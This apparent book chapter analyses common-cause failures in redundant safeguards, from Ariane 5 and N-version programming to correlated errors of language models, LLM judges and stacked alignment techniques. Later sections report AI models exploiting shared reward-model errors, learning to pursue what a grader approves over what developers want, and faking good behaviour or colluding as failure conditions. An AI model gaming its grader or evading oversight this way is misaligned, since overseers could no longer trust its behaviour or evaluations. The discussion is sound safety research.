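Most of the software came from Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the developers left it in to keep the software the same on both rockets.

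The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a limited range. The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds it up five times as fast.

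The standby unit failed 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit failed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Both shut down, as their specification required after any error. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, when the other unit is probably still working, but here it shut down two units whose hardware was working. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

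A third inertial reference unit with the same software would have shut down on the same Ariane 5 flight as the other two. The software's successful record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it was safe on Ariane 5, because Ariane 4's horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds of flight was never high enough to trigger the error.

A realistic test would have been much more useful than a third unit. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and engineers used simulated units to test the whole flight control system. The Board found that a ground test of a real unit with simulated flight data would have exposed the error. It recommended such tests, reviewers from outside the project, and sensors that keep sending their best estimates after an error. It also said engineers should assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods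 show that it is correct. A second team writing different software from the same specification might well have made the same mistake, because the specification omitted the new rocket's trajectory.

### How aircraft engineers look for shared causes

Civil aircraft regulations require that catastrophic failures not be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that engineers usually translate this into a failure probability of one in a billion per hour.

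Suppose two flight control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system may fail at most once in a billion hours. If the channels fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than required. But if just one in 10,000 of each channel's failures came from a shared cause, those failures alone would use up the entire allowance. For the nuclear plants' motor-driven pumps, the fraction is about one in 100. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the system must be this reliable.

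Aircraft engineers search for shared causes of failure instead of assigning them a single number. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* describes the three parts of this search in ARP4761A, the industry's safety assessment guideline. In a zonal analysis, engineers examine each compartment for hazards to the equipment inside it. In a particular risk analysis, they consider events such as fire, lightning or a bursting engine rotor, which can reach redundant systems in several compartments. In a common mode analysis, they check whether redundant parts share a design error, a manufacturing process, maintenance or software.

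A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and engineers multiply probabilities along it. According to AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction*, they use common mode analysis to confirm that the events they combined in the tree are independent in the finished aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on assessing aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309 1B*, also has a section on common-cause failures.

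This approach suits causes that engineers can find and remove, for instance by routing two cables through different parts of the fuselage. After the search, however, they multiply the probabilities as before, so the result does not account for causes that nobody found.

### Risks that the Space Shuttle models left out

The Space Shuttle programme provides a rare measure of how much risk early analyses can miss. In 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues estimated the risk of each earlier flight using NASA's latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The model gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. One early analysis had put the risk at 1 in 35, and another had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

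*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) calculates the known risk of a Space Shuttle flight by excluding the risks that the two accidents revealed, which leaves the risk a detailed analysis could have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times the known risk before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times the known risk before the 87th.

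These ratios measure gaps in the guarantee, but not correlation between components. Falling foam could destroy a shuttle by itself, as it did Columbia. The calculated risk was too low because engineers had omitted or underestimated some causes of failure, much as the robot's developers never considered polished stone.

The total risk also rose by about 80% during the programme, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam and more debris struck the vehicle. NASA had made the change to comply with a workplace safety directive. The changes after the Columbia accident lowered the risk by about 35%.

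The ratios depend on a reconstruction that may overstate the risk. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of completing all of them safely would have been only about 12%, though NASA may have been lucky.

Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for other systems:

| System | Early risk from all causes, compared with known causes |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 times |
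| Space Shuttle | about 5 times |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 times |
| Delta rocket | about equal |
| Nuclear reactors (core melt) | 4 to 10 times |

Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. For all the launchers, the total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed each hidden problem after it caused a failure. Learning this way helps little with a system whose first failure would be a disaster.

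The reactor figure is weaker evidence. Three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years is four times the rate predicted in 1975, which was one per 20,000 reactor-years. With only three events, a 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, and one of the three melts was at Chernobyl.

For new systems, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk. The margin ranges from about one times the known risk, for careful development with familiar technology, to nine times for new technology built under extreme time pressure.

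### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is meant to protect software against design errors. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its advocates expected programs written independently to fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

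Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decided from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated corresponded to about twenty years of operation, and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

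The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected in the whole experiment, and eight failed together on two inputs.

One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written across the country in Irvine failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures. The observed overlap is the upper Fréchet limit, the most that the two programs' failure rates allow.

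About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, a program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, and each time the first failed too. Knight and Leveson attribute the error to a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

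Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Voting still helped. Across all possible groups of three programs, a majority failed on an average of about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1.1. Three versions were therefore 19 times as reliable as one on average, but about 34 times less reliable than they would have been with independent failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were also worse than some single programs.

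### The dispute and a second experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the problem was too small, that the programmers were students doing classwork, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

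Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Faults that look unrelated can still make programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA programmers were also students, working from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms and so left less room for diversity. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that caused failures correlated with those of a student who had never programmed professionally.

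The UCLA figures also give some support to Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. After acceptance, testing and inspection found eleven more faults, including another identical pair. Identical faults made up about 2% of the faults found before acceptance and 18% of those found afterwards, though the counts are small.

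A NASA group led by David Eckhardt ran a larger test, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, using a process similar to UCLA's. One of Avizienis's former students took part in the analysis. The failures on 921,000 inputs were again not independent.

The average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.02%. If all versions had been equally reliable and independent, groups of three would have failed on about 0.011%. The observed rate was therefore higher by a factor of roughly 2 or more, compared with 34 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. As with any pair of safety layers, a given amount of correlation matters less when the layers are unreliable. The results seem to show that independence cannot be assumed, but they don't give engineers a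 standard correction factor.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why program versions can have dependent failures even when they are written independently. Their model picks a version at random from all those that programmers might write for a specification. The version fails on input x with probability θ(x), which varies because some inputs are harder than others. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a typical version.

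For a given input x, two versions written independently both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The algebra is the same as for state-of-knowledge correlation, except that the difficulty of the input replaces the unknown failure rate. If one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

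Suppose programmers write versions of the same program without copying from one another. Suppose also that 1% of inputs are hard, that a tenth of the versions fail on each hard input, and that no version fails on any other input. A typical version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts.

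In Knight and Leveson's data, two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If programs failed independently, the rate would have been p², or about 0.5 in a million, where p is the average probability that a program fails. Nearly all of the joint failures therefore come from the variance in failure probability across inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how correlated failures affect majority voting among software versions. In their main example, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the probability that the majority fails below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17.

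Adding versions to a majority vote helps only on inputs that most programmers get right. If 60% of possible versions fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. As the number of versions grows, the majority's failure probability approaches the probability of meeting an input on which more than half of all possible versions fail, plus half the probability of meeting one on which exactly half fail. Adding versions therefore cannot eliminate failures caused by a misconception that nearly every programmer holds. For example, if two teams wrote simulators for the delivery robot from the same building plan, and the plan wrongly described the polished stone floor as concrete, comparing their results would never reveal the error.

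The formula gives an average over many possible pairs. A particular pair may do better or worse, and two versions may even fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that developers can't estimate θ for a new project because that would require a large number of versions. The model therefore shows that multiplying two failure probabilities is too optimistic on average, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead.

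### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as other programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

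P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose half of all inputs are dark scenes and half are bright. Versions built with method A fail on 0.19% of dark inputs and 0.01% of bright ones, while versions built with method B do the reverse. Each version fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, any two versions would fail together on one input in a million. If failures are independent only within each scene type, an A version and a B version would fail together on 0.19 inputs in a million (0.0019 × 0.0001), and two A versions would fail together on 1.8 in a million.

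Even if the covariance is positive, mixing methods helps on average. For any two numbers a and b, 2ab is at most a² + b², so the versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for an AA pair and a BB pair. But if B is much less reliable than A, two A versions may be the best choice. The advantage is also limited to systems that work as long as one version works. Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make a vote among three versions less reliable.

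Negative covariance has little experimental support. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Developers can reasonably use different methods in the hope of reducing joint failures, but certifiers should not assume that joint failures are rarer than they would be under independence without measurements that show it.

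### The case for diversity and its critics

Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, though regulators did not rely on this diversity when they approved the aircraft. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping software teams apart would have restricted their communication with the system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against wrong requirements. This is a strong argument if the main danger is an error like Ariane's, because separate teams can't correct a mistake in the specification they all receive.

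Littlewood and colleagues reported in 2001 that no catastrophic failure of a system with diverse software had been attributed to a software design fault. This is only weak evidence that diversity improves safety, since single versions in such systems are also very reliable. All the controlled experiments they knew of found that using several versions together was more reliable on average than using one. In one experiment with professional programmers, adding a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

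Critics reply that the money spent on extra versions might achieve more elsewhere, since each version needs its own programming and testing, and the teams need careful coordination. But a single version gets harder to improve over time, because testing removes the most frequent faults first. A second version may then cost less than further work on the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, which changes this comparison but doesn't make the versions independent.

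If two diverse versions each fail on one demand in 1,000, developers seeking certification can't multiply those rates to claim one in a million for the pair. They could test the complete system instead, but to be 99% confident of that rate they would need about 4.6 million demands without a failure. A rate of one in 1,000 would need only about 4,600, so such tests are practical only for modest claims. Engineers completed one for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, for which regulators accepted a failure probability of one in 1,000 demands.

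### Shared software faults in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants are replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and the methods developed for pumps don't carry over easily. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems. Redundant channels of a control system may all run the same faulty software, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. One faulty control system may also disable several pumps and valves in different parts of the plant. They want analysts to model this second dependence explicitly, by showing which equipment each control system can affect, instead of using an alpha factor.

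Analysts still need to estimate how likely redundant channels running identical software are to fail together, but they have few recorded failures to work from. Idaho National Laboratory began a study of operating experience for the NRC in fiscal year 2024, and it was still under way in July 2026.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the missing data with expert scores. A component can belong to several groups, each with its own beta factor. Suppose three controllers run the same software, two of them share a maintenance team, and each controller fails on 100 demands in a million. If the beta factor is 0.9 for the software group and 0.05 for the maintenance group, all three controllers fail together from a software fault on 90 demands in a million, and the two that share a maintenance team fail together from a maintenance error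 on another 5. The remaining failures are independent, 5 for each of those two controllers and 10 for the third.

To set a beta factor, experts grade the system in eight categories, including diversity, similarity of inputs, testing and safety culture. Each grade carries a weight, and the beta factor is the scaled sum of these weights. Shorthill and colleagues prefer this to an older method that multiplies 19 scores between 0 and 1, because one good score can dominate the product. If 18 defences each score 0.99, which means they are almost useless, and the 19th scores 0.1, the older method gives a beta factor of only 0.083.

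In the additive method, the beta factor for hardware can be at most 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues widened the range for software to 0.001–0.999. If two controllers each fail on one demand in 10,000, a beta factor at the bottom of this range means they fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. At the top, they fail together about 10,000 times as often. The method rightly gives almost no credit for identical copies of a program. But a system's place in the range depends on experts' grades, and the experts may share the designers' misconception.

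## How correlated the errors of AI systems are

Developers can now get a second opinion on a task without a second programming team. They can give the task to several language models from different companies, or use one model to check another. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often that happens across hundreds of models, whereas Knight and Leveson's experiment covered 27 programs.

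### Wrong answers that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. Any two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

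| Leaderboard | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement found | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.127 | 0.423 | 100% |
| Helm | 0.333 | 0.60 | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

Suppose developers accept an answer only if two models both give it. On Helm's questions, this check would miss 60% of the cases in which both models are wrong, compared with a third if wrong answers were random. That makes a miss 1.8 times as likely, and on Hugging Face's questions it is 3.3 times as likely. These ratios don't account for how often both models are wrong. If that also happens more often than independence implies, the total increase in missed errors is larger.

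Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for these features. On Helm, the fitted agreement rate is 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer adds only about two points on Helm.

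Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee two different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

The link between accuracy and shared errors may partly come from the questions. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because accurate models would agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. If errors keep converging as accuracy rises, today's models share even more of them, but that is an extrapolation.

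In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared some of the ratings with a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret, because any quirk in the human rating counts as an error in every model. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' errors were independent.

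The CV results do show how correlated judgements can make it more likely that every layer fails. In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If they had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When they used language models to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview, roughly 60 times as many. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors.

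In another simulation, where each employer could hire one person, employers did best when they all used the most recent models. These were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate. Developers who replace a good model with a worse one to increase diversity may therefore lose more than they gain.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a judge gives higher grades to models that resemble it. Their measure of resemblance, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

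CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%, of questions. If they agree on 90% instead, CAPA is 0.46. Two models that were each right only half the time would agree on 33% by chance, so 90% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.85. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

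CAPA builds on an older measure, error consistency, which has the same form but counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the two models have the same error rate, error consistency is exactly the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for two safety layers. It is therefore the better measure for redundant safeguards, where it doesn't matter whether two layers fail in the same way. The two measures are equal when only two answers are possible, such as "block" and "allow", and each model simply picks one.

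Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51% right.

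Across all judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher grades. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

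Shared mistakes would inflate grades somewhat even if the judge had no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right, a second model gets 60% right, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. It wrongly fails the model on the 5% of questions that only the model gets right. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly passes the model on another 9%, and the model's grade is 64% instead of 60%. If wrong answers on four-option questions were random, the two mistakes would cancel and the grade would be correct. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

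The same problem affects weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the stronger model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from 75.1%. The gain was largest on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

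Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Like Kim and colleagues' agreement rates, similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

### Why separately trained models err alike

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since developers use much of the same public text, but neither study measured it directly. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that shared architecture contributes, though using different architectures may not help much. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even Mamba, which differs greatly from the usual transformer, may not make errors more diverse. They also found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so the later stages of training may contribute.

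One of those stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any trait that tends to accompany high scores becomes more common too, even if the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. Then

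change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s).

If 20% of answers have a trait and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely, the trait's frequency rises to 22%. The covariance is 0.02 regardless of why those answers scored well.

They tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost all of them, including the wrong ones in a later test. A weak model gains by following such suggestions because guessing among four options would be right only a quarter of the time.

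Two companies could therefore produce models with the same flaw without sharing any data or code, as long as their training tasks contain similarly helpful hints. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters. A model that could already do the arithmetic would benefit less from the hints, but the equation holds for models of any size.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

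Training may also favour one strategy across many tasks. The blog post *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple model. In each training environment, an AI either reasons about how it will be graded or uses a skill specific to that environment. Whichever earns more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about the grader has an initial advantage and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments strengthens it. With enough variety, it can win even if it starts out very rare. The post calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the sharp division between the two kinds of reasoning.

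An AI that used the same strategy in every environment would have the same weakness in all of them. For example, if it always did what it expected the grader to approve, it could fail in every environment where the grader would approve something different from what the developers wanted. For a safety certificate, this shared weakness would be like the wrong friction value that affected all ten cells of the corridor.

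The evidence so far is mixed, and convergence on a single strategy seems possible but not inevitable. One experiment taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another, and versions from later in training acted more in line with what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to solve different problems with different strategies from its earlier training data.

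### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often on the same data but from different random starting points. Developers use disagreement between its members as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Where data are scarce, the starting points affect the predictions more, and the members tend to disagree.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose each of K members has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

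variance of the average member's prediction error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

expected variance between members = σ²(1 − ρ),

where the first line refers to the error of the ensemble's averaged prediction. The shared part of the error appears in the first line but cancels out of the second. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the averaged prediction has an error of about 0.77σ. An analyst who took the members to be independent would estimate it from their spread as 0.32σ, too low by a factor of 2.4. With 50 members, the actual error would be 0.71σ and the estimate 0.1σ, so a larger ensemble makes the analyst more overconfident.

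If the delivery robot's developers trained five networks in a simulator with a concrete floor, all five would learn the friction of concrete. Their predictions for the polished stone corridor would be similar unless something in their inputs distinguished it from concrete, and more simulated data would make those predictions even more similar.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used an ensemble to protect robots that plan with a learned world model. The world model turns camera images into a compact internal description and predicts how each action will change it. A safety filter uses these predictions to override dangerous actions. In one simulation, the training data had no examples of a car entering a forbidden area. The world model predicted that a car entering the area would jump to a safe position,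 so a filter relying on that prediction would have let the car drive in.

Their solution treats strong disagreement as a hazard in itself. Several networks predict the next internal state, and the filter steers the robot away from any action on which they disagree by more than a set threshold. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

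| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| World model and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The ensemble prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter, but it overrode the robot 38% of the time instead of 7%. This is good evidence that its members disagree about many situations outside their training data.

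This is much weaker evidence that the networks in the ensemble disagree wherever they are wrong. They all learn from the same recorded runs and from internal descriptions produced by the same world model. If those descriptions omit a hazard in the image, no network in the ensemble can detect it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be biased even in situations that count as familiar. They chose the threshold by conformal prediction, which limits how often the filter raises an alarm in familiar situations but not how many dangerous situations it misses.

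### How optimisation finds a model's errors

An error in a small part of a world model can affect every decision if a planner always chooses the action with the best predicted result. Suppose the delivery robot can take any of 100 corridors, each with a true fall risk of 1%, and the model wrongly puts one of them at 0.1%. A robot that picked corridors at random would take that corridor on one trip in 100 on average. A robot that minimises predicted risk would take it every time and fall ten times as often as predicted. If the model had instead put one corridor at 10%, the robot would have avoided it, so the search selects only optimistic errors.

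Random errors have the same effect. Suppose developers compare 100 driving policies that all have a true fall risk of 2%, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 1.25%. With 10,000 policies it will average about 0.84%, because a wider search finds larger errors.

A second simulator can correct this if its errors are independent of the first one's, because its average estimate for the chosen policy would then be 2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second simulator underestimates by half as much as the first, and its average estimate is about 1.6%. Developers would probably take that as rough confirmation of the first simulator's estimate.

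A robust certificate protects against this selection as long as its uncertainty set contains the true model. The bound then holds for every policy at once, including one the developers chose because it looked best. If the set excludes the true model at a few states, an optimiser will tend to find those states.

Reward models learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained language models against either the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among them. Both methods greatly reduced the language models' tendency to find answers that scored well but were actually worse.

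Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, the language model could exploit errors that all the members shared. This makes sense, because a penalty for disagreement discourages the model from exploiting errors on which members differ, so optimisation concentrates on the errors they share. An ensemble that predicts well on ordinary data may therefore do much worse once a language model has been optimised against it.

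### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

Developers often plan to combine several methods of training AI systems to behave safely, so that one works if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers of protection that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

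Even correlation far below perfect removes most of that protection. If a tenth of each layer's failures came from a condition that made all ten layers fail, the probability of total failure would be about one in 100, a hundred million times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers
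- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model rates them by written principles
- weak-to-strong training
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger one on the combined result

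They then considered seven conditions that might defeat a technique, and used published findings and their own reasoning to judge each of the 49 combinations. They found a possible failure in 27 of them and were unsure about three:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
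| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

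RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that fit most easily into current practice, share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to their similar training process and their reliance on feedback being easier to give than the work is to do. A developer who combined all three would have little protection under any of those five conditions.

Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since the only condition that could defeat both is dangerous generalisation. But under most of the other conditions, only one of the two would still work, so the pair would be no more reliable than that technique alone. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice. According to the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering have no definite failure in common. But they expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than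 ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have a strong incentive not to use it.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and other experts might well fill in several of the 49 entries in their table differently. They say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it as prone to neither in the table. For Scientist AI, they describe extreme capabilities as a failure mode in the discussion but mark this as unclear in the table.

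The choice of conditions also affects the amount of overlap. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that false claims are easier to argue for than true ones in a debate. This is a sensible way to look for common causes, but 27 out of 49 shouldn't be taken as the proportion of failures that the techniques share. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail under different conditions.

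An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with the same entry might each fail 5% of the time when the condition occurs, or both might fail every time. To estimate something like a beta factor from the table, developers would also need the probability of each condition and the probability that the techniques fail together when it occurs.

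## Estimating the gap in a safety certificate

To estimate the gap in a guarantee, developers need to know how likely each shared condition is and how likely it is to defeat every layer at once. Nuclear engineers take such numbers from failure records where they can. Their method applies to a safety certificate only by analogy, because it was developed for pumps and valves, and a false belief in a world model may not behave like a steam leak in a pump room.

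### From shared assumptions to a number

Suppose the delivery robot has three safeguards for slides beside the stairwell: traction control, an emergency brake, and a gate that closes across the stairs when a camera detects a slide. To avoid needless stops, all three switch on only where the building plan shows the stairwell. As long as the designers' assumptions hold, each safeguard fails on one slide in 100, independently of the others. The developers therefore certify that at most one slide in a million ends in a fall.

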